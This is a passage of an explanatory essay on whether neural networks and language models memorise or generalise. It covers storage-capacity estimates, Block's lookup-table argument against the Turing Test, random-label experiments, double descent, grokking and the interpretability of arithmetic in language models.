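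The fact that a network can memorise its training data doesn't show that it does nothing more with ordinary data. Feldman cites an experiment in which researchers assigned random labels to the photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection. Standard networks still learned the assigned labels for more than 90% of the training images. No rule connected the pictures with the labels, so the networks must have memorised them. But when trained on the real labels, the same networks could recognise objects in new photographs.

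Retrieval means fetching information from a store. A language model with a search engine can copy the value of 2 to the power 100 from a web page without having memorised it, because the digits are in the model's input and need never have been in its parameters. Some researchers, including Hendrycks and colleagues in their test of long-term memory, also use "retrieval" for recalling a fact that is in the parameters, which does depend on memorisation.

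### How much fits in a parameter

A language model's storage capacity limits how much of its training data it can memorise. To measure this capacity, Morris and colleagues trained models on random tokens rather than ordinary text, because a model can predict much of ordinary text from general knowledge of the language. Knowing the first 63 tokens of a random sequence doesn't help a model predict the 64th, so it can only do better than chance by memorising the sequence.

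Each token was drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048 equally likely tokens, so it contained log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information, and a sequence of 64 tokens contained 704 bits. Morris and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 design on datasets of different sizes, for a million steps each. They used each trained model's predictions to calculate how many bits its dataset would still take to write down, then subtracted that number from the dataset's total information to find how much the model had memorised.

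Models stored small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the amount memorised levelled off at a limit that depended on the number of parameters. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 of the random sequences. This is 3.65 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues estimate about 3.6 bits overall, although the average over all the sizes they list was 3.51. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only to 3.83, so most of the extra precision did not help with memorising.

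The measured figure is a minimum, because a better training method might store more. It could also change with the network's design. An earlier study, which measured stored facts instead of random tokens, estimated about 2 bits per parameter.

Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is:

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes

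28.8 billion bits / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

With excellent compression, English text takes very roughly one bit per character to store. The passages in Carlini and colleagues' study averaged about 2.5 characters per token, or about 2.5 bits. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would take about 4.7 terabytes, around 1,300 times the capacity of the model, so such a model can't have stored most of its training text word for word.

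The largest models in the capacity experiments had 20 million parameters, so applying the result to a model with 8 billion means extrapolating by a factor of 400. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure, though, because even if all 16 bits of each parameter were available for storage, the model would have less than 0.01 bits per token.

But 3.6 gigabytes is still enough room for nearly 60,000 books of 100,000 words each, if the model stored nothing else. A passage that occurs a thousand times in the training data doesn't need to be stored a thousand times, so famous speeches, software licences and popular poems take up little of that space. This helps explain how a 6-billion-parameter model could have memorised at least 1% of the Pile, as Carlini and colleagues found. That 1% is about 8 gigabytes of raw text, which would compress to about 1 gigabyte, and a model of that size should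 hold about 2.7 gigabytes.

Memorisation is also very uneven. One of Morris and colleagues' models was trained on an English-language dataset that contained stray sentences in Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew, and most of the passages it memorised best were not in English. The model could repeat one whole Japanese passage when given its first token. A model that memorises an average of 0.002 bits per token could therefore store a few passages perfectly and nearly all the others not at all.

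The calculation also leaves room for 288 million small patterns, if each takes 100 bits. A pattern might be that "kind" often precedes "regards", or that a certain type of equation has a certain type of solution. People who say that language models store patterns usually mean something like this. The limit on capacity doesn't rule it out, but the patterns must be much more compact than the text they came from. Morris and colleagues found that their models started to generalise once the training data exceeded the models' capacity.

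### Block's conversation machine

A pure lookup table stores an answer to every possible input and does no computation beyond looking it up. The philosopher Ned Block described one in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* as an objection to the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Many people had taken the ability to pass this test as a definition of intelligence, or at least as sufficient for it. Before attacking this definition, Block improved it by defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of messages, whether or not a particular judge thinks of them.

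A person can type only so much in an hour-long test, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers who record every possible conversation in which the second speaker's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

The machine uses the recordings as follows:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
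2. The machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

If the programmers have done their work properly, the machine always gives a sensible reply. It can tell jokes, discuss philosophy and refer back to an earlier remark, because each recording contains the whole conversation up to that point. But Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its replies, as well as on whether they are sensible.

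Someone who thinks intelligence is just the ability to behave in a certain way will object that the machine is intelligent and our intuition about it is wrong. Block replies with a story about a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the grandmasters are playing each other. We would stop admiring his chess once we learned his method, although his moves hadn't changed. Block thinks this shows that we already care about how somebody produces a performance, so he isn't giving "intelligence" a new meaning.

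Block allows that a machine could be intelligent without thinking as people do. He imagines Martians who write books, make films and trade with us, but whose minds process information quite differently. He says it would be chauvinistic to call them unintelligent for that reason. His argument rules out only one very simple kind of processing, so it doesn't support the idea that a general AI must copy the brain.

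### Whether the machine could exist

The table would be absurdly large. Suppose that a conversation uses a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and has 100 positions. The number of possible strings is:

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. And 100 tokens is a very short conversation, perhaps 50 words. Most 100-token strings are nonsense, but the judge is allowed to type nonsense and the machine must have a sensible reply. Block estimated that an hour's conversation would require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, even counting only meaningful sentences. He suggested restricting the test to Basic English, which has 850 words. That would help little, because there would still be about 10²⁹³ possible strings for a 100-word exchange.

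The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, argued that the laws of physics rule out any such machine. He calculated how long a test it could pass using assumptions that favour the machine. He assumed that English speech contains 5 bits of information per word. At 200 words a minute, this is 16.7 bits per second, so after *t* seconds there are about 2^(16.7*t*) possible conversations. If the machine needs at least one bit of storage for each, the longest test it can pass is:

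*t* = log₂(storage in bits) / 16.7

Shieber first imagined a machine as large as the universe that stored one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. It could pass a test lasting up to 36.6 seconds. Making the universe ten times wider would add only 0.6 seconds, because each extra second of conversation multiplies the storage needed by about 100,000.

A machine that large would also be far too slow, since a signal would take billions of years to cross it. When Shieber required a signal to reach the edge of the machine and return during the test, the limit fell to 26.9 seconds, or about 90 words. For a machine one mile in radius with a more realistic storage density, it was 5.6 seconds. In the blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he writes that a test this short is no Turing Test at all.

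Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, made a related argument in his 2011 essay "Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity". Computational complexity is the study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. The lookup table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, because each additional token multiplies the number of possible strings by 50,000. A person can keep a conversation going without anything like that growth in memory. Aaronson thinks the interesting question is whether a reasonably small and fast program could pass the test, and the existence in principle of an enormous table doesn't answer it. A program that passed within those limits would have to do something much cleverer than look up replies.

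Block had anticipated both replies. He answered the objection about size by saying that the machine only has to be logically possible. If somebody defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, one conceivable unintelligent thing with that capacity refutes the definition, even if it could not exist in our universe. He compared this to rejecting a definition of life that accidentally included paper clips, which we could do without having a better definition.

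He also considered a definition that required both sensible replies and a method that avoids exponential growth. He replied that anyone who accepts the second condition has conceded his main point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system. I find this convincing against a purely behavioural definition. But Aaronson can accept that the internal process matters and still regard a long, unrestricted conversation as excellent evidence about it.

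This distinction settles most of the dispute between Block and Shieber. Block shows that passing a conversation test is not the same as being intelligent. Shieber shows we can be sure that anything that passes a reasonably long test isn't using a complete table. Similarly, a fair coin could in principle come up heads a thousand times in a row, so "always comes up heads" is a poor definition of a biased coin, but a run that long is still strong evidence of bias.

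### Where the table came from

In his 2008 essay "GAZP vs. GLUT", Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, asked where such a table would come from. He was discussing consciousness, but the argument applies to intelligence too. A table with a sensible reply to every conversation is extremely unlikely to arise by chance, so something must explain why it contains those replies. If the explanation is that somebody worked out what a thoughtful person would say in each case, then the thinking took place before the conversation.

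Block largely agrees, since he attributes all the intelligence the machine exhibits to its programmers. He compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also gives intelligent replies without being intelligent. Unlike a person answering over a radio, who hears the question, the programmers never learn what the judge typed.

Block and Yudkowsky disagree more clearly about a table that arose by chance. Block says it would be just as unintelligent as the original, because its processing would be just as simple. This is consistent with his view, but it means that the table's history, including the work of its programmers, can't be what makes it unintelligent. Yudkowsky's question about what produced the answers is more useful for real systems, where we can rule out chance.

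A language model comes from a training program and a vast amount of text, mostly written by people. When the model repeats a joke from that text, Block's verdict seems right, and the credit belongs to whoever wrote the joke. The verdict is much less clear when nobody had written the answer before. If a user asks for a joke about their own friends, for example, the model has no complete joke to copy, though the structure may come from older ones. Block says that if engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own.

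### How far real networks resemble the table

A large language model is not a complete lookup table for conversations. A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each occupies 16 gigabytes, yet it can calculate a probability for every possible next token after any of the 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 tokens. Almost none of those strings have ever occurred. The model can only respond to them by using the same parameters for many different inputs, which a lookup table never does.

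A model can be more than a pure lookup table and still not be intelligent. Block describes Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist in about 200 lines of code. If someone typed a sentence containing "father", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. ELIZA could respond to any message and was far too small to be a complete table, but it didn't understand what people typed. Block suggests that a program combining stored conversations with tricks like these might do as well as most people in a Turing Test.

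A sceptic about language models should therefore compare them with this hybrid instead of the table. The sceptic would then claim that a model stores millions of fragments and has some fairly shallow ways of combining them. Neither Shieber's calculation nor the limit on storage capacity refutes this claim, because the fragments can be small and each can be useful in many conversations. The dispute depends on how general the ways of combining fragments are, and we can find that out only by studying how models learn and how they perform on unfamiliar problems.

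The argument from size is also much weaker when the questions are fixed in advance. Shieber's machine needs an impossible amount of storage because the judge can say anything. But a table that could never get through a minute of free conversation could get full marks in an exam with 10,000 published questions. If each answer were 100 tokens long, storing all of them would take about 2.5 million bits, which is the capacity of about 700,000 parameters, or less than 0.01% of an 8-billion-parameter model.

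## How a network that can store its examples comes to learn rules

Large networks often do well on new cases, even when they have enough room to store every training answer and could fit their examples perfectly without learning any rule. Researchers still don't fully understand why.

### The random-label experiments

The random-label experiment that Feldman cites demonstrates the puzzle most clearly. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several standard image networks on random labels, with the same training settings they used for the real ones.

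One of their datasets was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten categories, so random guessing scores 10%.

| Network | Parameters | Real labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% / 85.8% | 100% / 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% / 76.1% | 99.8% / 9.9% |
| Plain network, three layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 100% / 52.4% | 100% / 10.5% |

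The networks needed only moderately more training to fit the random labels than the real ones. They could even fit labels attached to images of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and accuracy on new images fell gradually as the share of random labels rose. A network can therefore memorise wrong labels while learning something general from the right ones.

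These results undermined the standard explanation of generalisation, which was that a model does well on new cases because it is too limited to memorise. If a straight line passes close to a hundred points, for example, the points probably do follow a line, because a line couldn't have fitted a hundred random points. Rademacher complexity makes this idea precise by measuring how well a family of models can fit random labels:

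*R* = average over random labels of [ max over *h* of (1/*n*) Σ *σᵢh*(*xᵢ*) ]

- *n* is the number of examples.
- *σᵢ* is a random label for example *i*, either +1 or −1.
- *h*(*xᵢ*) is the prediction of model *h* for that example.

If the models can't fit random labels, *R* is close to 0, and the theory guarantees that accuracy on new cases will be close to accuracy on the training data. If they can fit any labels, *R* is close to 1, and the theory gives no useful guarantee. Zhang and colleagues' networks can fit any labels, yet they generalise. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* points out that the theory can still be true, because its worst case is far worse than what happens in practice.

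Another common explanation was regularisation, a group of methods that discourage complicated solutions. Weight decay, for example, shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. Regularisation helped but wasn't essential. The small Inception network in the table scored 85.8% on new images without any regularisation, and 89.1% with weight decay and randomly cropped training images. On the much harder ImageNet collection, a larger network scored 59.8% without regularisation and 77.8% with it. Regularisation also didn't prevent memorisation, since the ImageNet network could still fit about 90% of random labels with weight decay.

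The same network, trained in the same way, generalised in one condition but not the other. So a good explanation must involve the structure of the data and which of the many possible solutions training finds.

### Why training might favour rules

Training favours some solutions over others, even when they all fit the examples. Suppose a model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and predicts *ax* + *by*. Its only training example has *x* = 1, *y* = 1 and the answer 2. Any parameters that add up to 2 fit this example, including (1, 1) and (100, −98). If training starts from (0, 0), each step changes both parameters by the same amount, so it ends at (1, 1). For a new input with *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, the model predicts 1 with parameters (1, 1) but 100 with parameters (100, −98).

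Zhang and colleagues note that the same thing happens in linear models generally. Ordinary training that starts from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared parameters. But they warn that this explains only a little of the success of real networks. When they processed images of handwritten digits before fitting a simple model, its error rate halved from 1.2% to 0.6%, even though the size of the solution rose from about 220 to 390.

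Learning speed may also favour rules. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes work by Saxe and Sodhani suggesting that when a network could solve a problem in several ways, the way it learns fastest tends to dominate. If a rule fits a thousand examples, training on each of them strengthens it, while a memorised exception is strengthened only by its own example, so the network should often learn rules first. It can then memorise the exceptions without much harm (called benign overfitting), because they change its predictions only for similar inputs.

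### Double descent

In double descent, a model's error on new cases falls, rises and then falls again as the model gets larger. The traditional view predicts only the first fall and the rise, on the grounds that a very small model misses real patterns and a very large one overfits.

The peak comes roughly where the model is just large enough to fit all its training examples. Suppose we have ten noisy measurements and want to draw a curve through them. Only one polynomial of degree nine or less passes through all ten points, and it may swing wildly between them. Many curves from a more flexible family pass through all ten points, and training may produce a smooth one.

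A similar peak can appear when the model's size is fixed and the amount of data increases. Morris and colleagues could locate it because they had measured both the information in the data and the capacity of their models in bits. Performance on new text got worse as the data approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the data exceeded it. For their models, this happened at around 100,000 passages of 64 tokens each, depending on the number of parameters. One possible explanation they give is that a model without room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages, which leads it to generalise.

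Double descent also occurred with random strings, where there is no rule to learn. The best possible prediction for a new random string is to give every token the same probability, so the later improvement can only have come from the models becoming less confident in wrong answers. Double descent alone is therefore not evidence that a network has learned a rule. Still, the explanation based on sharing is plausible for large language models, whose training text can be more than a thousand times their capacity.

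### Grokking

A toy network with room to store all its examples can memorise them and learn the rule much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered this in small transformers with about 400,000 parameters, and the title of their paper, *Grokking*, is now the standard name for it.

"Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" describes experiments with modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. In arithmetic modulo 12, for example, 7 + 8 = 3, because eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock. In the best-known experiment, on division modulo 97, the network trained on half of the 9,312 possible equations. Each number was a separate, meaningless symbol, so nothing in the network's input showed that 15 was close to 16, or that either was a number. The network had to fill in the rest of a table of symbols, as in a Sudoku.

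The network got nearly all of its training equations right in fewer than 1,000 steps. For a long time it showed almost no ability to solve the others, and its penalty for wrong predictions on them grew until about 100,000 steps. It then began to improve, and after nearly a million steps it solved almost all of them. Anyone who had stopped the training at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

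The delay depended on the amount of data. In a task about rearranging five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the network trained on about 25–30% of the equations, removing one more percentage point raised the typical training time by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would make training take five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, accuracy on the training and test equations rose roughly together. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed compared with most of the other methods they tried.

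The network didn't learn every rule. For *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, it failed to generalise within 100,000 steps, even when it trained on 95% of the table. Longer training might have changed this, but the result shows that a network won't necessarily find the rule behind its data, even when that rule is a simple formula.

Grokking may also be much less dramatic outside arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced it with handwritten digits, film reviews and data about molecules, but the effect was relatively weak and required a slightly unusual training setup.

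### A network that adds with sines and cosines

A sudden rise in accuracy doesn't show what a network has learned. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a toy one-layer transformer added numbers modulo 113. It had learned from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it added by combining rotations around a circle.

The method is easier to follow modulo 12. Each number is an angle on a clock face, at 30 degrees per hour, so 7 is 210° and 8 is 240°. To add 7 and 8:

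1. The network looks up the cosine and sine of each angle. They are about −0.87 and −0.5 for 7, and −0.5 and −0.87 for 8.
2. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B* = 0

   sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B* = 1

3. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, which is three o'clock. The network finds this by giving every possible answer *c* a score of cos(2π(7 + 8 − *c*)/12), which is greatest when *c* = 3.

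With only one such wave, the wrong answers on either side score nearly as well as the right one. They get 0.87 modulo 12, and more than 0.998 modulo 113. The network therefore adds up several waves that go round the circle at different speeds. In the table, the fast wave turns five times as quickly as the slow one:

| Answer *c* | Slow wave | Fast wave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
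| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| **3** | **1** | **1** | **2** |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Both waves peak at the right answer but have different heights at the neighbouring answers, so the gap between the best answer and the next best grows from about 0.13 to 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five waves.

They tested this explanation by changing the network. Removing any one of the five waves from its output made it significantly worse, while removing everything except the five reduced its error by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in one layer with the formulas their explanation predicted, and the network's accuracy didn't change. These tests are much stronger evidence than finding patterns that look like waves, because a pattern can be present in a network without affecting its answers.

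They then used the five waves to see what happened before accuracy jumped. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

- **Up to epoch 1,400,** the network memorised its training pairs. Removing the five waves made no difference to how well it did on them.
- **From 1,400 to 9,400,** removing the waves hurt its performance on the training pairs more and more, so it was gradually switching to the trigonometric method. It still did badly on new pairs.
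- **From 9,400 to 14,000,** weight decay removed most of what it had memorised, and it began to solve new pairs.

The sudden jump was therefore the end of a gradual process. The trigonometric method needed smaller parameters than the memorised answers, so weight decay favoured it once it worked. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without regularisation. Power and colleagues did see grokking without weight decay, but they trained on small random batches, which add noise and may have had a similar effect.

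This network is a clear counterexample to the claim that neural networks can only store examples and interpolate between them. It was trained on fewer than a third of the sums and could do almost all the others by a method that works for every pair. But its rule applies only to the 113 symbols in its vocabulary. It couldn't add modulo 114 or apply what it had learned to multiplication. The experiment shows that training can find a rule that fills in the rest of an addition table, which is a much narrower ability than recognising when a rule applies to a new kind of problem.

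### Memorising and generalising at different speeds

If a network has room to store its training data, it might seem that it should always memorise first. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that this isn't so. They trained small transformers of many sizes on division modulo different prime numbers and measured two times for each size:

- **Memorisation time** is the number of epochs the network needs to fit random answers containing as much information as the real training answers.
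- **Generalisation time** is the number of epochs it needs to solve 99% of new equations when it trains on the real ones.

The smallest networks learned neither the training equations nor the new ones. Somewhat larger networks learned both together, even when their estimated capacity was well above what they needed to store the answers. These networks generalised faster than they memorised. Still larger networks memorised faster and showed grokking, learning the new equations only after a delay.

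The reason is that memorising speeds up greatly when a network has spare room. If *f* is the information in the training answers divided by the network's capacity, then:

memorisation time ≈ 12 × *e*^(11.1*f*) epochs

Larger networks memorise the same data faster, taking about 37 epochs when the data would fill 10% of the network's capacity, compared with about 1,000 when the data would fill 40%. Generalisation also gets faster as networks grow, but less steeply than memorisation does.

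Across ten primes, the size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which grokking began (a rank correlation of 0.988), although grokking typically began at about 32% below the predicted size. Song and Ye then used their fitted equations to predict that for primes above about 168, no size of network would grok in every run. This was roughly right, since it held for the three largest primes they tried, but they found five exceptions among smaller ones. The errors in their predictions also varied in size with the training settings, so the theory would need recalibrating before it could be applied elsewhere.

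Another of their results concerns division modulo 113. Half the table is 6,328 equations, and storing the answers as a lookup table would take about 43,000 bits. These networks could store only about 0.8 bits per parameter, so they should need about 55,000 parameters to memorise the answers. Yet the smallest networks that mastered the task had slightly fewer parameters than that, so training had apparently found something more compact than a list of answers.

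Morris and colleagues' explanation of double descent can't be a complete account of generalisation. Running out of capacity may force a network to share information between examples, but Song and Ye's middle-sized networks learned the rule without first memorising the examples, even though they had enough capacity to store them. One rule fits every example in their task, but ordinary text also contains names, dates and accidents of wording that no rule predicts, so a limit on capacity may matter more there.

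### Stored patterns that merge

Pham (2026) argues in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* that memorising and generalising, which the experiments so far treat as competitors, can result from a single process. He describes this process using the theory of associative memory.

An associative memory retrieves a whole pattern from a damaged or partial one. In the classic version, the Hopfield network of 1982, each stored pattern is like the bottom of a valley in a landscape. A damaged pattern starts somewhere on the slope and rolls down to the stored one. The area that leads down to a given valley floor is called its basin of attraction. When the network stores too many patterns, extra valleys appear between them, containing blends that nobody stored. Pham thinks creativity begins in these "spurious states", which researchers traditionally saw as errors.

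Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In one study's simplest example, the training data are points on a circle. A model trained on two points forms a separate valley around each and can reproduce only those points. With about nine points, valleys appear where there was no training point. With 1,000, the valleys have merged into a continuous channel around the whole circle, and the model can produce points anywhere on it. Collections of real images showed the same sequence. As the training set grew, copies of training images became rarer, blends appeared briefly, and then most of the output was new images.

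Pham found something similar in text, using diffusion models with 24 million to 384 million parameters. He corrupted sentences and measured how much of each the models restored. Models with little training data restored their training sentences well and unseen ones badly. As he added data, they got worse at restoring training sentences and better at restoring unseen ones, until they restored both almost equally well. Larger models needed more data to reach that point, as one would expect if they had more room to memorise. A model could also show both behaviours within one sentence, recalling some words confidently and replacing others.

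This is perhaps the best support so far for the idea that enough stored patterns can turn into something general. In the circle example, the model learned the shape from the points, without being given the equation. However, it learned only where the data lie. Nothing in the example suggests that it could draw a circle twice as large, which would be easy for someone who knew the equation. Pham's models also work differently from the leading language models, which predict text one token at a time, so the results may not carry over to them.

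### Inside large language models

The grokking results come from toy networks that each learned one task from a complete table, often over thousands of passes through the same examples. A large language model learns many tasks at once and trains on most of its text only a few times. Nobody can list all the methods such a model has learned, but researchers have examined parts of some models, again often studying arithmetic.

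In a 2024 paper, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported that several language models do arithmetic with what they called a "bag of heuristics". They identified the parts of each model that mattered for simple sums and examined the individual neurons there. Many responded to a particular pattern in the numbers and raised the probability of a matching set of answers. For 47 + 35, one neuron might raise the probability of answers between 75 and 90 and another that of answers ending in 2, and only 82 fits both. Together, these partial rules explained most of the models' accuracy.

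This is closer to the sceptic's picture of stored fragments with shallow ways of combining them than to the method children learn at school, which works for numbers of any length. It still goes beyond a lookup table, because a neuron that favours answers ending in 2 helps with countless sums that the model has never seen. But language models may not differ so sharply from Nanda and colleagues' toy network. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three mid-sized language models represent numbers partly as positions on circles and add them by a similar trigonometric method. Different parts of a model may use different methods for the same sum.

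Another approach is to remove what a model has memorised and see what else it loses. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) does this using curvature, which measures how sharply the model's average error rises when its parameters change in a given direction. Curvature is high for a mechanism the model uses for many different texts, because even a small change affects all of them. It is low for a mechanism that only recites one passage, because changing it ruins the recitation but barely affects the average. The researchers therefore removed the low-curvature directions and kept the rest.

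The edited language models recited much less of their training data but could still write coherently. Their other abilities suffered unequally:

| Ability | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|
| Reciting training text | Strongly reduced |
| Arithmetic | Disproportionately reduced |
| Recalling facts without a source | Disproportionately reduced |
| Answering from a text in the prompt | Largely preserved, occasionally improved |
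| Logical reasoning without numbers | Largely preserved, occasionally improved |

Removing the machinery for recitation did not badly damage logical reasoning, as it should have if reasoning were only recitation. This is good evidence that these models contain something more widely shared than stored passages. The loss of arithmetic is harder to interpret. It is consistent with many specialised heuristics, but sums are rare in ordinary text, so even a general method for adding might have little effect on the average error. The edit could then remove that method along with the memorised passages.

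In another 2024 paper, Laura Ruis and colleagues traced the answers of two language models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, back to their training data. Using a sample of 2.5 billion training tokens, they estimated how much each document had influenced the models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematical problems. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For mathematical problems, the most influential documents usually did not contain the answer. Many of them instead showed how to solve that type of problem, for example with a formula or code, and the same documents tended to influence many problems of one type.

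This suggests that the models had learned procedures from worked examples. The evidence is indirect, since the influence of a document is only an estimate and the researchers could search only part of the training data. The missing answers might have been in the rest, but that wouldn't easily explain why the same documents helped with problems that had different answers.

*Generalization or Memorization* (Zhang, 2025) proposes a detector that uses the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3 models to tell whether they are memorising or reasoning at a given moment. To train it, Zhang used prompts such as famous quotations and trivia as examples of memorisation, and new mathematical word problems as examples of generalisation. He kept a memorisation prompt only if the model's repeated answers to it were very similar, and a generalisation prompt only if they varied. But a detector trained this way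 could simply learn to recognise quotations and word problems. A fairer test would use the same kind of question throughout, with some of the answers known to be in the training data.

A model can use both heuristics and general procedures, so the studies of each don't necessarily conflict. To find the slope of a line through two points, it could follow the general procedure of dividing the difference in y by the difference in x, but do each subtraction with a bag of heuristics. People do something similar in long multiplication when they follow a general method but recall 7 × 8 from memory. A reasoning model has more opportunity to work this way because it writes out its steps. But the language models in these studies were much smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so the studies don't show how far those systems rely on general procedures.

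## The argument that stored patterns add up to general ability

If most human competence is recall, as 7 × 8 is in long multiplication, a network might become generally intelligent by storing enough patterns. The argument for that view has four premises:

1. Much of human competence is recall of stored patterns.
2. A system can handle rare cases only if it has stored them.
3. A large network with limited storage has to find structure that many cases share.
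4. Recombining stored pieces produces solutions to new problems.

Hardly anyone defends all four together. Psychologists, learning theorists and enthusiasts for large networks have each supplied part of the case.

### How much of human skill is recall

The classic evidence comes from chess. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a good club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions on an empty board. On the first attempt the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. The master's advantage disappeared when the pieces stood at random, so it came from recognising familiar groups, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembering each as a single "chunk", rather than simply from a better memory. Simon later estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of chunks.

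Finding a good move is a different task from rebuilding a position, and strong players also calculate. Chase and Simon answered that a familiar pattern brings a plausible move to mind, so the player has much less to calculate. AlphaZero gives this some support. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by Gwern, it could play at a professional level without search, using only its network's immediate output. But it needed search to play at its best.

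Craig Stanfill and David Waltz went further in 1986 and proposed memory as the basis of reasoning. Their program pronounced English words without pronunciation rules. It stored thousands of words with the sound of each letter. For each letter of a new word, it looked for stored letters in similar surroundings and copied the sound of the best matches. The "c" in "cinder", for example, would match the "c" in "city" better than the one in "cat".

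Reusing stored cases works only if the program can tell which ones are relevantly similar to the new case. For pronunciation, comparing the neighbouring letters is usually enough. In a legal argument or a mathematical proof, recognising which earlier case is relevant may be most of the difficulty, and storing cases doesn't by itself enable a program to do that.

Jeff Hawkins, founder of the handheld computer company Palm, applied the idea to the whole cortex in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. In his memory-prediction account, the cortex stores sequences of patterns, recalls a whole sequence from part of it, and uses the recalled sequence to predict what comes next. Higher levels store more abstract versions, which he argues is why we can recognise a tune in a different key.

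One of Hawkins's arguments is about speed. A neuron takes about 5 milliseconds to respond, and a person can recognise a cat in a photograph within half a second. The longest chain of neurons is therefore about 100 steps, far too few for an ordinary computer program, so Hawkins concluded that the brain must retrieve the answer instead of calculating it. The conclusion doesn't follow, because millions of neurons can work at the same time in each step. Image networks recognise cats by calculation, using 100 layers or fewer.

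People also rely on patterns more than they notice. The essay *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* describes a GPT-2 story in which unicorns have one horn in one sentence and four in the next. Readers can easily miss such errors when skimming, but they notice them when they concentrate. Recall explains this ability to stop and check less well than it explains the rest of human competence. The first premise is plausible if "much" means most routine performance, and doubtful if it means nearly everything.

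### Why rare cases have to be stored

Feldman proved his result about memorisation for data with a "long tail", in which a few types of case are common and a great many are rare. Photographs of birds, for example, vary by species, angle and background, and some combinations hardly ever occur. He assumes that an algorithm can often do no better than guess about a type until it has seen an example. For types that occur exactly once in the training data, the theorem is:

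expected error ≥ lowest possible error + *τ* × *m*

- *m* is the expected number of these one-off training examples that the trained model gets wrong.
- *τ* is the expected frequency of a type, given that it occurred exactly once in the training data.

Suppose there are 1,000 training photographs. Besides the common types, there are 200 unusual types and 10,000 freakish ones:

| | Unusual types | Freakish types |
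|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each type | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance that a type occurs exactly once | 37% | 1% |
| Expected number that occur exactly once | 74 | 99 |
| Accuracy lost by not storing them | 7.4 points | 0.1 points |

Here *τ* is about 0.00043, so a model that got all 173 one-off examples wrong would lose about 7.5 percentage points of accuracy. Storing the 74 unusual examples would be enough to avoid this loss. But an algorithm that has seen each type only once can't distinguish them from the 99 freakish ones, which are nearly useless, so it has to store all 173. This explains why the best image networks memorise outliers and even some mislabelled pictures.

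Feldman's example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the *i*-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. With 50,000 types and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their type, and an algorithm that doesn't fit them is about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible one.

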